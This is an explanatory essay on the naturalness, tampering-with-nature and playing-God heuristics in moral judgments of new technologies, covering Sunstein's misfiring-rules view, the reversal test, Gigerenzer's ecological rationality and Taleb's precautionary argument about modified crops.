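# Naturalness and playing-God heuristics in moral judgments of new technologies

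## What the naturalness and playing-God heuristics are

When an oil leak kills more than 1,200 seabirds, people tend to judge the outcome as worse if the oil came from a platform than if it came from a natural seep in the seabed. Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014), in *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards*, found this difference when they gave participants short descriptions of spills. In both descriptions, which Siegrist (2018) reproduces, a large amount of oil leaks into the sea, and the final sentence about the dead birds is the same. They differ only in whether the oil comes from a platform or from channels and cracks in the rock of the sea floor.

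The human-cause penalty is the extra badness people assign to a harm because humans rather than nature caused it, when the harm itself is equal. It is one of a wider group of reactions in which a thing's origin affects how people judge it. Shoppers favour foods and medicines labelled "natural". Many people object to cloning, genetically modified crops or attempts to slow ageing because they see these as unnatural or think the scientists are playing God. Psychologists mostly study such reactions as heuristics. Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about whether they are mistakes, and calling them heuristics slightly favours the view that they are.

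### An easier question in place of a hard one

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that replaces a hard question with an easier one. Kahneman (2002), in his Nobel lecture *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, calls this process attribute substitution. A person sets out to assess one attribute of something (the target attribute), but a related attribute comes more readily to mind (the heuristic attribute), and the person reports that one instead. His example is a survey that asked college students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had had in the past month. The two answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but their correlation rose to 0.66 when the dating question came first. In Kahneman's interpretation, thinking about dates left the students with a feeling about that part of their lives, which they then used to judge their lives as a whole.

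A moral heuristic is a short-cut of this kind for deciding what is right or wrong. For example, whether it is wrong to release gene-edited mosquitoes so that fewer children catch malaria depends on how many lives the release would save, what else might die out with the mosquitoes, whether the people living there agreed to it, and whether anyone could undo it. Few people can work that out on the spot. Deciding whether the release is unnatural takes only a second, because somebody altered an animal's genes in a laboratory. A person who answers this easier question and reports the answer as a verdict on right and wrong has applied the moral heuristic "do not tamper with nature". Kahneman stresses that the person understands the original question but doesn't notice the swap.

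"Is it unnatural?" is only one candidate for the easier question. Siegrist and Sütterlin favour another, roughly "how does this make me feel?", and a third is "is someone overstepping?" A gene-edited mosquito may well prompt all three, so it is hard to tell which one shapes people's judgment.

Kahneman describes a strict test for substitution. Participants read a sketch of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., whom the experimenters had designed to resemble students in the less popular fields. One group ranked nine fields by how much Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group, given reasons to distrust the sketch, ranked the same fields by how likely he was to be studying them. The second group's rankings should have followed the sizes of the fields, but they followed resemblance instead. The correlation between the two groups' average rankings was 0.97.

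Waytz and Young (2019), in *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science*, used a similar design for moral judgments of scientific procedures. One group rated how far each procedure involved playing God, and another rated how acceptable it was. The two sets of ratings were correlated, but much more weakly than in the Tom W. case, as one would expect if playing God is one of several factors in the judgment. Waytz and Young also concede that people may call something "playing God" to justify a condemnation they have already made. In that case, "heuristic" would be the wrong word, because people would have made the moral judgment before considering the easier question of whether the procedure involved playing God.

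### Preferring the natural, tampering with nature, playing God

A naturalness preference means favouring the natural version of a thing or hazard over a human-made one, even after hearing that the two are equal. Waytz and Young cite earlier work in which people preferred natural products to chemically identical human-made ones. The preference need not be moral, since a person can like cotton better than polyester without thinking it wrong to make polyester.

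Tampering with nature is the perception that an activity interferes with natural processes in a way it should not. This is a moral objection, and a person can hold it without preferring natural products. Someone can happily wear polyester and still object to geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate.

In *Tampering with Nature*, a systematic review, Hoogendoorn, Sütterlin and Siegrist (2021) found that researchers had no clear definition of tampering and often used the term interchangeably with naturalness. They suggest that tampering is related to naturalness, morality and how controllable an activity seems. The lack of a clear definition matters because perceived tampering is a strong predictor, sometimes the strongest, of how risky people think a technology is and whether they accept it. If agreeing that something "tampers with nature" is already partly a moral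 judgment, some of that predictive power may come from asking people nearly the same question twice.

Aversion to playing God is disapproval of humans taking powers that people think belong to God, nature or another higher authority. The objection is to who decides. For one of their studies, Waytz and Young defined playing God as taking the role of a higher, metaphysical power to intervene "in natural or human affairs", which includes many cases that don't involve nature.

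Participants in Waytz and Young's pilot study saw emitting carbon monoxide while driving as tampering with nature but not as playing God, and saw airline chief executives conspiring to fix prices as the reverse. A plausible explanation is that the executives control what happens to many travellers from a position nobody granted them, whereas a driver pollutes the air without claiming any special authority. When Waytz and Young later asked people for their own examples of playing God, the answers included gene editing, running a small business and deciding which garden insects to kill. The aversion to playing God does not require belief in God. On Waytz and Young's account, the higher authority can be fate or nature, and an atheist with the same objection might phrase it as "do not tamper with nature", which is probably one reason people confuse the two ideas.

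Three shoppers might choose an ordinary tomato over a genetically modified one for different reasons. The first likes the ordinary kind better. The second thinks that moving genes between species interferes with something people ought to leave alone. The third thinks that no seed company has the standing to redesign a plant. Proof that the modified tomato is safe might persuade the first shopper, if her preference was about health, but it doesn't address the third shopper's objection.

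Objections also differ in whether large benefits or small risks can outweigh them. Absolute opposition means saying that a practice should be banned however large its benefits and small its risks. Someone who would accept genetically modified rice once it prevented enough vitamin deficiency in children may have a serious objection, but not an absolute one. The human-cause penalty comes in degrees, so a person can rate the platform spill as slightly worse than the seep without wanting to ban anything.

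### Natural by history and natural by composition

People could judge how natural a thing is by what it contains or by what has happened to it, which the psychologist Paul Rozin calls content and process. In *The Meaning of “Natural”*, Rozin (2005) asked American college students and adults in the Philadelphia jury pool to rate the naturalness of things before and after a change such as freezing, adding or removing components, mixing, domestication or genetic engineering. A thing's history affected the ratings more than its contents did. Inserting a gene from another species lowered the ratings most. Domestication lowered them much less, although it greatly changes both the genes and the visible traits of a species.

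Other results in the same work fit this pattern less well. Chemical changes lowered naturalness ratings much more than physical ones, so composition has some effect. Mixing water from different natural sources made little difference, but contact with something unnatural lowered the ratings. Rozin explains much of this by contagion, the idea that a brief touch can leave a lasting taint.

For example, if someone adds a trace of minerals to spring water and then removes them, the water's content is unchanged. On Rozin's account, it should still seem less natural than before, because people have processed it twice.

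In the two spills, the dead birds are the content of the outcome, and the platform or the seep is its history. A person who judges by history won't see any inconsistency in rating equal outcomes differently, and repeating that the numbers match may not change their mind. However, Rozin's participants rated only naturalness, so his findings explain how people answer that easier question but don't establish that they substitute it for the harder question of right and wrong.

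### Omission bias

Omission bias is a separate tendency that often produces the same judgments. People who show it judge harm done by acting as worse than equal or greater harm allowed by not acting (Baron and Ritov, *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*). In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) gave people pairs of options, one an act and one an omission, with the same intentions, motives and consequences. Participants often rated the harmful omission as less immoral, or as a less bad decision, than the harmful act, and these ratings were associated with the belief that omissions do not cause outcomes.

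*Omission bias*, a preregistered replication with 313 participants, found the effect again when separate groups read about the act and the omission. It is less certain how general the effect is. Baron and Ritov note that some researchers have reported the opposite, a bias towards action, and that others suspect people favour whatever is normal, which is often doing nothing.

Omission bias concerns the difference between acting and failing to act, while the human-cause penalty concerns the difference between a human cause and a natural one. A worker who opens a valve and a worker who leaves a leaking valve alone both bring about a human-caused spill, so if people blame the first worker more, that is omission bias. Two coastguards who each ignore an oil slick, one from a platform and one from a natural seep, have both failed to act. If the deaths from the platform's oil still seem worse, that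 is the human-cause penalty. The platform story that Siegrist and Sütterlin used describes only an oil leak and doesn't mention any human action.

Reluctance to vaccinate could come from a tendency to judge harm from actions as worse than harm from omissions, or from a tendency to judge harm from manufactured products as worse than harm from nature. A parent who refuses a vaccine risks harm from a natural disease through an omission, while a parent who accepts it risks harm from a manufactured product through an act. Reluctance alone is therefore poor evidence for either tendency.

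### Illusions, learned values and three views

Psychologists compare such reactions with perceptual illusions because both can come from a cue that usually works. Kahneman's example is blur, which is a good guide to how far away mountains are. But people who rely on it overestimate distances on foggy days and underestimate them on clear ones, and they mostly fail to correct for the weather even though they know what it is. He also shows a drawing of two horses that are the same size on the page, though one looks much bigger because the viewer sees depth in the picture. If "do not tamper with nature" works like blur, it could be right most of the time, wrong in predictable conditions, and equally convincing in both cases. However, anyone can check the horses' sizes with a ruler, while there is no agreed way to measure wrongness, so the comparison can suggest but not prove that a moral reaction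 is an error.

The same difficulty arises for computer systems that learn from people's verdicts. A learned value model is trained on human judgments or text to score how good or bad an action or outcome is, and AI developers use such models to steer what chatbots produce. In a common design, people pick the better case in each pair, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the choices. If the scores of two cases differ by *d*, a standard formula predicts that people will pick the higher-scoring one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). A difference of zero predicts an even split, and a difference of 2 predicts about 88%. If most raters call the platform's spill worse than the seep's, training will push the platform's score below the seep's. The data contain the choice but not the reason for it, so a rater's slip affects the score in the same way as a considered value.

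Kahneman allows that some apparent substitutions are just sensible interpretations of the question, as when a fan predicts the winner of a basketball game by thinking about which team is stronger. There are three main views on whether the naturalness and playing-God reactions deserve a similar defence. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, on whom Waytz and Young draw, treats them as rules of thumb that often serve people well but fail when the reason behind the rule is absent. Others defend them as sound rules for people who can't foresee what an intervention will do. Mark Spitznagel and Nassim Taleb, whom Waytz and Young quote, make a similar argument when they oppose genetically modified food because errors in nature stay confined. A third view is that naturalness and limits on human power have moral worth of their own, so a person who objects to an intervention as unnatural may have answered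 the hard question itself.

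## The view that these rules of thumb misfire

Most everyday moral rules have exceptions. Lying is wrong, for example, but not when a lie would save someone's life. Sunstein (2005), in *On moral intuitions and moral heuristics*, treats moral heuristics as rules of this kind. The paper replies to two dozen commentaries on his longer article *Moral Heuristics*, which gives "do not play God" and "do not tamper with nature" as examples.

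### From a useful rule to a universal one

Sunstein argues that when a simple rule works well for a type of problem people meet repeatedly, they come to treat it as a universal principle rather than a summary of those cases. When a new case resembles the old ones but lacks the feature that made the rule sensible, they apply the rule anyway. Because they think the rule is universal, the verdict seems obvious to them, and anyone who disagrees seems callous or even monstrous. Sunstein concludes that even a very firm moral intuition can be unreliable in a case unlike the ones that shaped it.

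His clearest example is about car safety rather than nature. The decision researchers Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two equally priced cars. In a serious accident, drivers of the first car had a 2% chance of dying. Drivers of the second had a 1% chance of dying from the crash, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag would kill them. For every 10,000 drivers in serious accidents, about 200 would die in the first car and about 101 in the second. Over two-thirds of participants chose the first car. When asked to choose simply between a 2% and a 1.01% risk, people picked the lower one, so they had understood the numbers.

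Sunstein thinks these people were applying the rule "punish, and do not reward, betrayals of trust". The rule makes sense for a babysitter who steals from the family, because the theft also destroys trust that is hard to rebuild. But an airbag is only a product, and he thinks people should choose it if it lowers their total risk.

Koehler and Gershoff disagreed with this reading of their experiment. They pointed out that an airbag death can also damage trust in car makers and safety agencies, so it may be reasonable to give something up to avoid one. Sunstein replied that this is circular, because airbag deaths have those wider effects only if people are already averse to betrayal. The same disagreement could arise over naturalness. If modified food makes people anxious, the anxiety is a real harm, but it isn't evidence that they were right to be anxious.

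Rachlinski (2008), in *Heuristics, Biases, and Philosophy*, reads Sunstein's argument as an attack on the way philosophers work. Many philosophers test moral theories by checking whether they match people's intuitions about cases, though nobody would build mathematics on untrained intuitions about numbers. Sunstein is more cautious and accepts that philosophers can keep adjusting principles and intuitions until they fit together, provided they remember that some of the firmest intuitions may come from heuristics.

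### Weak consequentialism as a benchmark

To say that a rule of thumb has misfired, one needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists who study factual judgment can check answers against logic and arithmetic. In one of their best-known experiments, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice, and judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second description, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

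Sunstein admits that ethics offers nothing so simple. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their effect on total welfare, could call everyone else's morality a collection of shortcuts to welfare. An opponent could reply that utilitarianism is itself a shortcut that usually gives good answers but sometimes gives terrible ones, and neither would persuade the other.

Sunstein therefore proposes a benchmark that people with different theories could share. This is weak consequentialism, the view that the social consequences of a law are relevant, other things being equal, to what the law ought to be. A weak consequentialist doesn't have to maximise welfare and can count violations of rights among the bad consequences. Sunstein thinks that some errors are visible even without this much theory. For instance, people choosing how to fight a disease that threatens 600 lives mostly prefer a programme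 that saves 200 for certain over a gamble. When they are told instead that 400 people will die under the same programme, most prefer the gamble, and few moral theories could justify both answers.

Matthew Adler, a law professor, found an ambiguity in Sunstein's benchmark, weak consequentialism, that matters a great deal for judgments about tampering with nature. It could mean that consequences count for something, or that they count for enough to outweigh other considerations in many cases. Suppose that a ban on a genetically modified rice would leave thousands of children short of a vitamin. A supporter of the ban might say that the children matter, but that interfering with nature matters more. She accepts that consequences count for something, so by Sunstein's definition she has made no mistake. To show that she is mistaken, he needs the stronger version, which is much more controversial.

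Sunstein concedes most of this. He writes that if people believe in not tampering with nature as a basic principle, his examples "do not involve blunders at all". His remaining argument is a hunch that most people, on reflection, would agree that their intuition had misfired by their own standards.

Some evidence supports the hunch. The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported pilot work in which most participants at first agreed with arguments against biotechnology, including designer babies. Their opposition fell considerably when he asked them to imagine China raising its population's average IQ to 165 and dominating high technology. Sunstein also cites research by Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner, in which values that people had called absolute became less so once they thought about the trade-offs. However, Tetlock's studies were small, and people who drop their opposition because a rival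 country is pulling ahead may still think the practice is wrong but have decided that falling behind would be worse.

### Cloning, pesticides and modified food

Human cloning is the main case in Sunstein's discussion of playing God. When he was writing, most Americans rejected it and thought the law should ban it. He separates cloning to produce a child from cloning to produce cells for medical treatment, and asks what people fear. Parents might treat a cloned child as a means to their own ends, or the child might suffer psychological harm or severe physical problems. He suspects that many people replace these hard questions with an easier one, whether scientists are playing God. The bioethicist Leon Kass had argued that there is wisdom in the repugnance people feel at cloning, immediately and without argument. Sunstein takes that immediacy as a sign that people are using a heuristic.

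He says he is agnostic about whether cloning is wrong. He allows that the revulsion might reflect legitimate concerns, and that a belief that began as a heuristic can turn out to be correct for reasons its holders never considered. But he also writes that the rule against tampering with natural human reproduction clearly misfires, which is hard to reconcile with his agnosticism. Showing that a rule misfires requires a case where it condemns something acceptable, and he hasn't decided whether cloning is acceptable. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) would be a better candidate, but he mentions it only as a kind of tampering that people have got used to.

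His argument is stronger on pesticides, because the error there is about facts. Drawing on Rozin's work, he reports that people overestimate the cancer risk from pesticides and underestimate the risk from natural carcinogens. They assume that natural things are safe, although natural disasters kill more people than human-made ones do. Measurements can settle these factual questions, but not whether a harm is worse because humans caused it. A shopper who learned the true cancer figures could still think that a death from pesticide is worse than a death from a natural toxin.

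Sunstein argues that the rule against tampering with nature shapes public objections to genetically modified food, and sometimes its regulation, even where there is little evidence of risk. He adds that food companies work hard to get the word "natural" on their labels, although whether an additive is natural or artificial has little or nothing to do with whether it is harmful.

The philosopher Paul Weirich thought that ordinary caution could explain the same objections. People may distrust safety assessments because the industry pays for them. They also don't mind tampering with nature to prevent tooth decay, which suggests that they follow a milder rule, such as "tampering with nature is risky". Sunstein replied that Weirich had no evidence about how people actually reason and had merely proposed different heuristics. The first complaint is fair, but it applies almost equally to Sunstein,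 who offers little direct evidence that people who oppose modified crops follow the rule he describes. The second weakens his own case more than he seems to notice. A person who thinks that tampering is risky will change her mind when she sees good evidence of safety, so her rule would misfire much less often than "do not tamper with nature".

### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose working around the missing benchmark by checking a person's judgment against her other judgments to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for the way things are. This bias overlaps with a preference for what is natural, because the natural level of something, such as human lifespan, is often its present level. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) explains that the bias could distort ethical decisions because nobody can foresee all the effects of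 a major change, so people rely on intuition, which favours leaving things alone.

The test works for any quantity that could go up or down. If someone thinks that raising it would have bad consequences overall, and that lowering it would too, she has to explain why neither change would improve matters. If she has no explanation, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

LessWrong's *Reversal test*, an entry on a discussion site about rationality, applies this to lifespan. Suppose people live to 80 on average, and a critic thinks an average of 120 would be bad because the world would become crowded and the old would never give up their jobs. If she also thinks an average of 40 would be better than 80, her position is consistent, but she ought to welcome measures that shorten lives. Most critics would presumably deny that 40 would be better.

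In that case she thinks that average lifespans of 40 and 120 years are both worse than 80. If how good a world is changes smoothly with its average lifespan, there is a peak somewhere between 40 and 120. But the peak could be at 65 or 100, and nothing she has said puts it at 80. Her worry about crowding, for example, would favour 70 over 80. Bostrom and Ord, quoted on LessWrong, reason that only a tiny share of the values a quantity could take can be peaks. It would be a coincidence if the actual value were one of them, so anyone who thinks it is has to give a reason.

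Some people will insist that 80 is about right. For them, Bostrom and Ord add the double reversal test:

1. Imagine that some natural factor is about to push the quantity in one direction, and ask whether it would be good to intervene to keep it where it is.
2. If so, imagine that the natural factor later fades away, and ask whether it would then be good to undo the effect of the intervention.
3. If not, there is a strong initial case that the intervention would have been good even without the natural factor.

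"The Reversal Test" (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a case in which a chemical that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. A safe gene therapy then permanently raises intelligence by just enough to compensate. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, which would leave people cleverer than they were before the contamination. It would be absurd to poison the water again to prevent this.

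The lifespan version could start with a pollutant that speeds up ageing and will cut the average lifespan from 80 to 60. Doctors have a safe treatment that permanently adds 20 years, and nearly everyone agrees that people should take it. Decades later the pollutant clears, and because the treatment is permanent, people will now live to 100. Anyone who thinks the government should not bring the average back down to 80 has accepted a world in which people live to 100. The treatment would have produced the same world if doctors had offered it when the air was clean.

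Keeping things as they are can mean keeping lifespans at 80 or not interfering, and the story separates the two. In ordinary debates about life extension, both are reasons to oppose the treatment. Once the pollutant clears, however, keeping lifespans at 80 requires interference, so a critic has to decide which of the two she cared about.

Bostrom and Ord conclude that, once status quo bias is removed, the case for enhancing human intelligence is very strong in terms of consequences. But someone who thinks that nobody has the authority to set the human lifespan could agree that living to 100 would be better than living to 80. She could oppose both the treatment in clean air and shortening lives later, for the same reason, and neither test would reveal a contradiction in her views. The tests are therefore much less effective against the objection that a longer life isn't ours to choose than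 against the claim that it would be bad.

### Good reasons for keeping things as they are

The reversal test doesn't show that every preference for the status quo is a mistake. According to the passage quoted on LessWrong, people can often meet the test's challenge. They can try to do so in at least four ways.

A critic could argue that the transition to longer lives would disrupt pensions, careers and inheritance, and that this disruption could outweigh the gains even if longer lives are better. The test allows for this defence. But the objection is to the transition, not to living to 120, so the critic would have to show that a one-time disruption outweighs a benefit that every later generation receives.

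The test also allows for risk, but even the double reversal does so incompletely. Suppose that the treatment has side effects as bad as losing 5 units of value, that living to 80 instead of 60 is worth 10 units, and that living to 100 instead of 80 is worth only 2. A sensible person takes the treatment when the pollutant arrives, because 10 is more than 5. When the pollutant clears, she does not want to shorten her life, because the extra 20 years are worth something and she has already suffered the side effects. Yet she would have refused the treatment in clean air, because 2 is less than 5. These answers are supposed to reveal bias, but she has none. The argument works only if the treatment is close to harmless, so it depends on Bostrom and Ord's assumption that the enhancement is medically safe.

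Third, the critic might appeal to evolved balance, arguing that natural selection has already tried many alternatives and that changing one part of the body may upset others. This too is a legitimate answer, since it gives a reason to expect the present value to be near an optimum. But selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, in conditions that have mostly disappeared, so there is little reason to expect it to have produced the lifespan that is best for the people living it.

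Attachment to what exists is the hardest defence to assess. Someone may value a human life with its familiar stages because it is the life she knows, much as a family might keep an old house when a slightly better one is for sale. The reversal test doesn't rule this out, because she has given a reason for preferring the current lifespan to a longer or shorter one. But the defence is weak because her reason would favour any lifespan that happened to be current, and people in a world where everyone died at 60 could defend 60 the same way. The double reversal test at least requires her to decide whether, if lives had already become longer, she is attached enough to 80 to want them shortened.

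The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord's test is useful in fewer situations than they believed. He also argues that they need to modify their description of it and that they missed one way of meeting the burden of proof.

### Whether these are short-cuts at all

Several commentators accepted that people follow rules against tampering but denied that such rules are heuristics. The psychologist Ilana Ritov argued that a heuristic works without deliberation. People who set a punishment according to how outraged they feel, for example, are usually unaware that they are doing so. Opposition to cloning may start as an emotional reaction, but the person then consciously adopts the rule "do not play God" and stands by it. Ritov calls this a deontological rule, one about what a person may do whatever the consequences.

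She gave the example of someone who believes that nothing can outweigh the survival of species. This person might refuse to take an action that would destroy one species but save five others, even after hearing exactly what the outcomes would be. Such a person is hard to describe as answering an easier question without noticing, since they have been given the harder question and still give the same answer.

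Sunstein replied that many apparent deontological rules are best seen as rules of thumb that people have come to treat as absolute, and he cited the work in which people held such values less firmly when they considered trade-offs. This is a reasonable guess about how some people came to hold the rule, but it doesn't address Ritov's point about those who have considered the trade-offs and still hold it.

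Barbara Fried, a law professor at Stanford, explained why the dispute is hard to settle. In a factual task, everyone can tell the goal from the short-cut. If you are estimating how many words in a novel end in "ing", the goal is the correct number, and thinking of examples is a means of reaching it. But when someone says humans shouldn't alter nature, it isn't obvious whether she is using the rule to avoid harm or cares about nature for its own sake. Fried proposed that an intuition should count as a principle only if the person still holds it as an end in itself after examining it hard alongside her other principles. Sunstein agreed that this test might support many of his examples.

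Another worry is that this kind of explanation is too easy to produce. Rachlinski observes that Sunstein seems at times to be inventing new heuristics, including "do not play God", but counts this in his favour, because highly specific short-cuts fit the evidence that people differ in how they judge. Tetlock was less satisfied. If every questionable judgment gets its own heuristic, naming the heuristic does little more than redescribe the judgment. The explanation still lacks a theory that predicts when people will apply the rule and when they won't.

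### Trained intuition and moral competence

"Do not tamper with nature" could be a good intuition even if it is not a considered principle. The psychologists Karen Bartsch and Jennifer Cole Wright compared moral judgment with expertise. A chess master can spend only five to ten seconds on each move without playing much worse, and a ski racer adjusts her posture on a steep turn without working anything out. Beginners need rules, which they gradually replace with a feel for the situation as they become experts. Bartsch and Wright suggested that morally mature people may likewise just see what matters in a case.

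Sunstein accepted a good deal of this. He agreed that quick intuitions can do better than explicit principles, and that they save people every day from acting on monstrous principles. But he took the argument as praise for moral maturity and not for heuristics. The comparison with chess also has a problem that is especially serious for new technologies, because a chess player can quickly test her intuitions over thousands of games, while nobody has had thousands of chances to judge human cloning and see how things turned out. Sunstein makes the related point that people are especially likely to use unreliable heuristics on questions at the frontier of science. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and others have shown that simple rules can do very well in the settings they suit, and Sunstein doesn't claim that people would be better off without their moral heuristics.

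Mikhail (2005), in *Moral heuristics or moral competence?*, objects to the whole approach by comparing moral judgment to language. Linguists must work out what a fluent speaker knows before they can say which of her sentences are mistakes. Mikhail argues that Sunstein offers a theory of moral mistakes without a theory of the underlying competence, and that weak consequentialism is too vague to provide one. He also defends the use of strange hypothetical cases, which Sunstein distrusts, because researchers throughout the cognitive sciences use unfamiliar examples to find out how the mind works.

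Sunstein illustrates this with two well-known cases. Most people would switch a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person instead of five. Most would not push a stranger off a footbridge to stop it. Sunstein thinks there is no difference in principle between the two cases and that a generally sound rule against throwing people to their deaths has misfired. Mikhail argues that people unconsciously work out the structure of each action. Pushing the stranger is a means of saving the five, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect. The law often relies on the same distinction, for example when it forbids armies to target civilians but sometimes permits attacks that will foreseeably kill some.

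Sunstein doubted that people make such elaborate calculations without knowing it. He replied that even if they do, Mikhail hasn't shown that anyone should trust the results in situations people never meet in ordinary life. He pointed again to the disease problem, where people judge identical outcomes differently, as proof that intuitions can go wrong.

Mikhail and Sunstein both have a point, because Mikhail asks what rule people are following and Sunstein asks whether they should follow it. For tampering with nature, though, the second question is hard to answer without answering the first. Many people who object to cloning accept vaccines and fluoride, so the rule they follow can't be a ban on all interference. Until somebody works out what it does prohibit, critics can't say with confidence when it misfires.

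## The view that they are sound rules under ignorance

In the airbag problem, people were told each car's death rate, so Sunstein could say which choice was better. People judging a new technology seldom have such figures. Gigerenzer (2010), in *Moral Satisficing*, distinguishes small worlds, where a person knows every option, consequence and probability, from large worlds, where some of these are unknown and surprises can happen. Unlike roulette, releasing gene-edited mosquitoes is a large-world problem. If simple rules can beat careful calculation in large worlds, distrusting what is human-made might be a sound rule when people know little.

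### Simple rules in large worlds

Gigerenzer uses "heuristic" to mean a mental process that ignores some of the available information and doesn't try to compute the best possible answer. His main example is investing. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for a method that uses past returns to find the ideal mix of investments, but he split his own retirement savings equally among the alternatives. Studies found that the equal split did better than Markowitz's method on various financial criteria, even when the method had ten years of stock data. The method has to estimate how each investment behaves, and with so little data the estimates contain large errors. The equal split avoids these errors because it requires no estimates. With 50 investments, the method would need about 500 years of data to outperform the equal split.

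Ecological rationality is the study of which environments suit a given rule. A rule that works well in one environment can work badly in another, so Gigerenzer says heuristics are neither good nor bad in themselves. For instance, most people seem to follow the rule "if there is a default, do nothing about it" on organ donation. In France and Austria, where the law treats people as donors unless they opt out, 99.9% are potential donors. In Germany, where people have to opt in, about 12% are.

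A similar argument could support the rule "prefer what has been around for a long time". The rule ignores nearly everything about a new food, including its safety tests. Ignoring the tests is a serious fault if they are informative, but an advantage if they mostly measure the wrong things. The rule need not be specifically moral. Gigerenzer (2023) argues in *Moral Intuition* that people solve moral and non-moral problems with the same heuristics, so a habit of avoiding strange berries could also lead people to object to gene editing.

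Sunstein (2005), in *Fast, Frugal, and (Sometimes) Wrong*, replies to an essay by Gigerenzer and repeats that moral heuristics can misfire. Their views are closer than one might expect, since Gigerenzer writes in *Moral intuition = fast and frugal heuristics?* (2008) that heuristics explain what people do and "are not normative ideals". They disagree more about the alternative to heuristics. Sunstein wants people to check their rules against the consequences, but Gigerenzer doubts that anyone can work out the consequences reliably in a large world. He argues that a partial attempt needn't come any closer to the best answer than a simple rule does.

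The investment example doesn't settle which of them is right about tampering with nature. Researchers could compare the equal split with its rival on real data, and everyone agreed that the goal was to make money. A fair test of "do not tamper with nature" would need a long list of past technologies, a verdict on each under the rule and under case-by-case judgment, and some agreement about which turned out well. Thalidomide would count in the rule's favour and anaesthetics against it.

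### Ruin and how far a mistake can spread

A defender of the rule therefore has to describe an environment in which distrust leads to better outcomes. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) do this for one kind of risk in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. Under their version of the principle, if people suspect that an action could severely harm health or the environment worldwide, its supporters must show with near certainty that it is safe. They would apply this only where the harm could amount to ruin, an irrecoverable loss such as human extinction.

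A bet can have a high average return and still ruin most people who keep taking it. Suppose a gambler stakes all her money each round, with a 90% chance of multiplying it by 1.5 and a 10% chance of losing it all. Her money grows by 35% a round on average, because 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. If many people play 20 rounds, their average wealth will be about 400 times what they started with. But the chance of lasting 20 rounds is only 0.9^20, or about 12%, so about 88% of the players will have nothing and the rest will be enormously rich. The average is therefore a poor guide for a single player who can't start again, and humanity is in that position with the planet.

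Small risks of ruin also add up. With a 1 in 10,000 chance each time, the probability of surviving *n* exposures is (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*, which is about 37% after 10,000 exposures and less than 1% after 50,000. Taleb and colleagues conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. This goes too far, because ruin never becomes certain if the risk shrinks fast enough. If the first exposure carried a 1% risk and each later one carried half the risk of the one before, the total risk would stay below 2% no matter how many exposures followed.

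According to this argument, natural changes seldom cause ruin because their effects tend to stay local. A mutation starts in one place, oceans, deserts and mountains slow its spread, and harmful variants usually die out locally. Life has survived trillions of such variations over about three billion years. Natural variation across the whole planet is mostly thin-tailed, meaning that no single event dominates the total. Body weight is also thin-tailed, since nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, while wealth is fat-tailed, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion.

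Taleb and colleagues argue that human activity makes risks more like wealth, because trade, transport and finance connect places that used to be separate. Before the 2008 financial crash, data going back to the 1980s looked stable, but banks had become so interdependent that trouble in one could bring down others. Natural events sometimes spread worldwide too, as when dust from a meteor impact fills the atmosphere, but the major extinctions have come millions of years apart.

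Sunstein criticised the precautionary principle partly for relying on a false belief that nature is benign. Taleb and colleagues reply that their argument relies only on nature's track record, and that Sunstein fails to separate local harm from global ruin.

Their argument also sorts technologies differently from most people's sense of what is natural. They would judge a small number of nuclear power stations by ordinary costs and benefits, even though reactors are highly unnatural, because an accident would do its damage locally. An invasive species is entirely natural, but they treat it as an example of dangerous connectedness. Asking whether something is natural is at best a substitute for asking whether it has had a long trial and whether a mistake could spread everywhere, and it is unnecessary for anyone who can answer those two better questions directly.

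### Replies on modified crops

Taleb and colleagues' main example of a technology to restrict is genetically modified crops. These crops can breed with wild plants, after which nobody can recall the new genes. They also reach almost everyone: nearly 90% of American maize was genetically modified in 2014, and many processed foods contain maize.

Supporters of genetically modified crops reply that farmers have been changing plants for thousands of years. Taleb and colleagues answer that selective breeding is slow and its failures die out locally, whereas engineers can move a fish gene into a tomato and plant the result widely within a few years. The difference is real, but it has more to do with the speed and scale of planting than with how the gene got there. A modified crop that farmers introduced a few fields at a time over many decades would avoid much of the objection.

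The potato is a harder case for them because it came to Europe suddenly from the Americas and did not wreck the environment. They reply that potatoes had developed gradually in their original surroundings, and that a few lucky outcomes don't make the next introduction safe. The second point is sound, but the first is weak because a long trial in the Andes couldn't show what potatoes would do in Ireland. They also use the Irish potato famine to show the danger of planting a single variety over large areas. Those potatoes came from ordinary breeding, so the famine is evidence against monoculture, not genetic engineering.

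Golden rice, which contains a precursor of vitamin A, could help malnourished children. Taleb and colleagues compare using modified crops against hunger to playing Russian roulette to get out of poverty, and they note that there are other ways to supply vitamins. But the comparison assumes that modified crops carry some risk of ruin. They show that modified genes could spread widely and irreversibly, but not that this could cause ruin. A gene that made weeds harder to kill on every continent would be very expensive, but farming would continue. Under their own classification, a risk that spreads everywhere still calls only for ordinary calculation if its tails are thin. Their case therefore depends on the claim that engineering a plant from the top down produces fat tails, which they support mostly with general reasoning about complex systems.

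They dismiss the suggestion that biologists should settle this, saying that nobody asks an expert on roulette whether he is a carpenter. But a roulette expert can calculate the odds because somebody has counted the pockets on the wheel. Probability theory alone can't establish whether planting modified maize could lead to ruin, because that depends on facts about plants.

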